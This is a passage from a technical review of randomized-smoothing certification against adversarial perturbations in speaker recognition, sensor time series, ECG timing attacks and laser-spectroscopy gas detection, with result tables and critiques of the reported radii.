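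A full vote should therefore certify roughly four-fifths of recordings against any change of up to 0.001 per sample. An attack of that size left the undefended network with 2.2 per cent accuracy. For speech with an RMS level of 0.1, this is a PSR of −40 dB, about 26 dB better than Park and colleagues' largest median radius. The 97.7 per cent accuracy at the 0.01 limit is not certified, because that attack has a length of 2.45 and 10,000 votes at σ = 0.2 can certify lengths only up to 0.64.

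Many voice-security systems must also accept speakers who were not in the training data. They convert each recording to a vector, called an embedding, and choose the enrolled speaker whose stored vector is nearest. A certificate must prove that the nearest speaker stays the same, and it holds only for the current list of speakers because a new enrolment can add a closer competitor. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to this setting and tests several models on VoxCeleb 1 and 2, two large collections of recorded speech.

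Korzh and colleagues describe their work as the first certification of voice biometrics. It is probably the first devoted to the subject, but *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) had already used smoothing in a speaker-identification experiment. There, certified accuracy rose when a smoothed classifier first determined the speaker's gender, narrowing the candidates for the classifier that identifies the speaker.

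### Time series and self-ensembles

Short sensor recordings take less computation to certify than speech. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used series of 60 to 300 numbers and tried to enlarge the certified radius by making the base classifier's scores steadier.

Averaging several separately trained networks does this but multiplies the training time. Dong and colleagues instead trained one network on noisy series with a random tenth of the time points set to zero. At test time they applied five fixed masks of this kind to each noisy copy, averaged the network's five outputs, and counted the result as one vote. The certificate is valid because the network and its five masks form one fixed base classifier.

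Their argument concerns the margin, the correct class's score minus a rival's. If the outputs under $m$ masks each have the same variance and any two have correlation $\zeta$, averaging multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(m-1)}{m}.$$

If the margin under the smoothing noise is roughly Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then with two classes the correct one receives a share $p_A=\Phi(\mu/s)$ of the votes, and the radius is $\sigma\mu/s$. Averaging the margins over five masks with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 60 per cent of its original value and increases the radius by 29 per cent. At a correlation of 0.9, the radius grows by only 4 per cent. The correlation may well be high, because all five masked copies contain the same noise and keep nine-tenths of the points. The calculation also assumes that masking leaves the average margin unchanged.

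The next table gives results at σ = 0.4 for two datasets, ChlorineConcentration (chemical sensor readings) and CricketX (motion recordings). The accuracy and radius are for InceptionTime, a convolutional network. The last column gives the success rate of a PGD attack of ℓ2 length 0.25. Against ordinary networks, the attack's success rate was 98 per cent on ChlorineConcentration and 22 per cent on CricketX.

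| Dataset | Base classifier | Accuracy | Mean radius | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | One network | 59.5% | 0.243 | 55% |
| ChlorineConcentration | Five networks | 61.7% | 0.361 | 35% |
| ChlorineConcentration | One network, five masks | 58.5% | 0.532 | 24% |
| CricketX | One network | 83.1% | 0.814 | 12% |
| CricketX | Five networks | 84.6% | 0.862 | 8% |
| CricketX | One network, five masks | 84.4% | 0.862 | 10% |

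On CricketX, the masks increased the radius by 6 per cent without reducing accuracy, and matched five networks in about a fifth of the training time. They gave no benefit on CricketX against attacks of length 1, which succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent against the single network.

The larger gain on ChlorineConcentration is less convincing. At σ = 0.8 and above, every model's accuracy settles at about 55 per cent while the mean radius keeps growing. A classifier that nearly always predicted the most common class would behave like this, and attacks on it would rarely succeed. The masks may partly be pushing the network towards such predictions.

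Dong and colleagues' mean radii are also more trustworthy for comparing their methods than as absolute values. At σ = 1.6, one version with 54.5 per cent accuracy has a mean radius of 3.75. If errors counted as zero, as is usual, 1,000 votes could give it a mean of at most 2.15. Dong and colleagues state that they used Bai Li and colleagues' Rényi formula, which at Dong and colleagues' confidence level allows no more than about $2.0\sigma$ for 1,000 votes, but several of the reported means are close to $2.5\sigma$.

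On CricketX, masks lowered the accuracy of LSTM-FCN, a network that reads the series in order, from 72.6 to 68.7 per cent. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to such networks' sensitivity to missing values. Masks also make each vote take five times as much computation. For series on which the vote is already nearly unanimous, an engineer could use the same computation for 5,000 votes without masks, which raises the maximum certified radius from $2.46\sigma$ to $2.99\sigma$.

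### Distances that allow for timing

For some time series, a small ℓ2 distance is a poor description of what a person would overlook. A heartbeat that arrives slightly late looks almost the same to a doctor, but its sharp peaks no longer overlap the original ones. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, therefore measure changes to electrocardiograms by the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of signal moved times how far it moves. For two series $u$ and $v$ with one value per time step, it is

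$$d_W(u,v)=\sum_i\left|\sum_{j\le i}(u_j-v_j)\right|.$$

Moving a spike of height 1 by one sample gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and moving it by 50 samples gives 50. The ℓ2 distance is 1.41 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues adapted PGD to this distance, and their attack succeeded against most of the networks they tested. They then tried Wasserstein smoothing, a method from image research, as a defence. Each inner sum in the formula is the amount of signal that flows from one time step to the next, so the Wasserstein distance is the ℓ1 norm of these flows. Adding noise to the flows and applying an existing ℓ1 certificate therefore gives a guarantee in Wasserstein distance. The defence recovered some accuracy but had little effect in many cases.

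The right distance depends on what the attacker can change. The ℓ2 distance suits an attacker who adds a signal of limited power, while the Wasserstein distance is better suited to one who can alter the timing of a stored recording. If the whole series shifts together, the time-shift certificates described for radio apply more directly.

### Identifying gases from their spectra

Smoothing can help a gas sensor cope with ordinary changes in measuring conditions, but a certificate may not cover those changes. In *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments*, Sy (2025) built a classifier for 12 volatile organic compounds, such as ethanol. Its input is 229 numbers that record how strongly a gas absorbs radiation between 220 and 330 GHz. Higher pressure broadens the absorption lines, so a network that has learned a compound's spectrum at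 one pressure may not recognise it at another.

Sy trained on one spectrum per compound, all at the same pressure, and made 1,000 altered copies of each by broadening the lines, adding noise and shifting the baseline. The final system, VOC-certifire, also alters each test spectrum many times in these ways and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. The table compares it with simpler versions.

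| Training data | Vote at test time | Accuracy on simulated spectra | Errors on 36 measured spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pressures | No | 97.4% | 3 |
| One pressure | No | 47.5% | 30 |
| One pressure, altered copies | No | 81.7% | 18 |
| One pressure, altered copies | Yes | 99% | 1 |

Here the vote raised accuracy on unattacked inputs, whereas smoothing usually lowers it. A likely reason is that the network was trained on altered spectra, so altering the test spectra made them more like its training data.

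Sy presents the system as certified, using Cohen and colleagues' theorem. That theorem requires Gaussian noise of a fixed σ, but the description of the vote also includes broadening and baseline shifts. The theorem still applies if every copy receives Gaussian noise of the same σ and the other changes are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Changes made after the noise become part of a random base classifier, and changes made before it cannot move two spectra further apart, provided the broadening preserves the total area of each line. If σ varies between copies, the radius must be calculated from the smallest value.

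The printed radius formula mistakenly has $\sigma^2$ where the theorem has $\sigma/2$, so it understates the radius when σ is below 0.5 and overstates it when σ is above 0.5. Sy also plots certified radii for other kinds of noise, to which the Gaussian formula does not apply.

Even a correct radius would cover only small additive errors in the spectrum, such as detector noise or a slight baseline drift, and a change in pressure can change the spectrum much more. The transformation-specific smoothing of Li, Rimanic and colleagues would fit better, because it handles Gaussian blur in images and line broadening is a similar operation. Collisional broadening is Lorentzian, and applying it twice is equivalent to applying it once with the two widths added together. A vote over random widths could therefore certify a range of extra broadening, although real lines in one spectrum do not all widen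 at the same rate.
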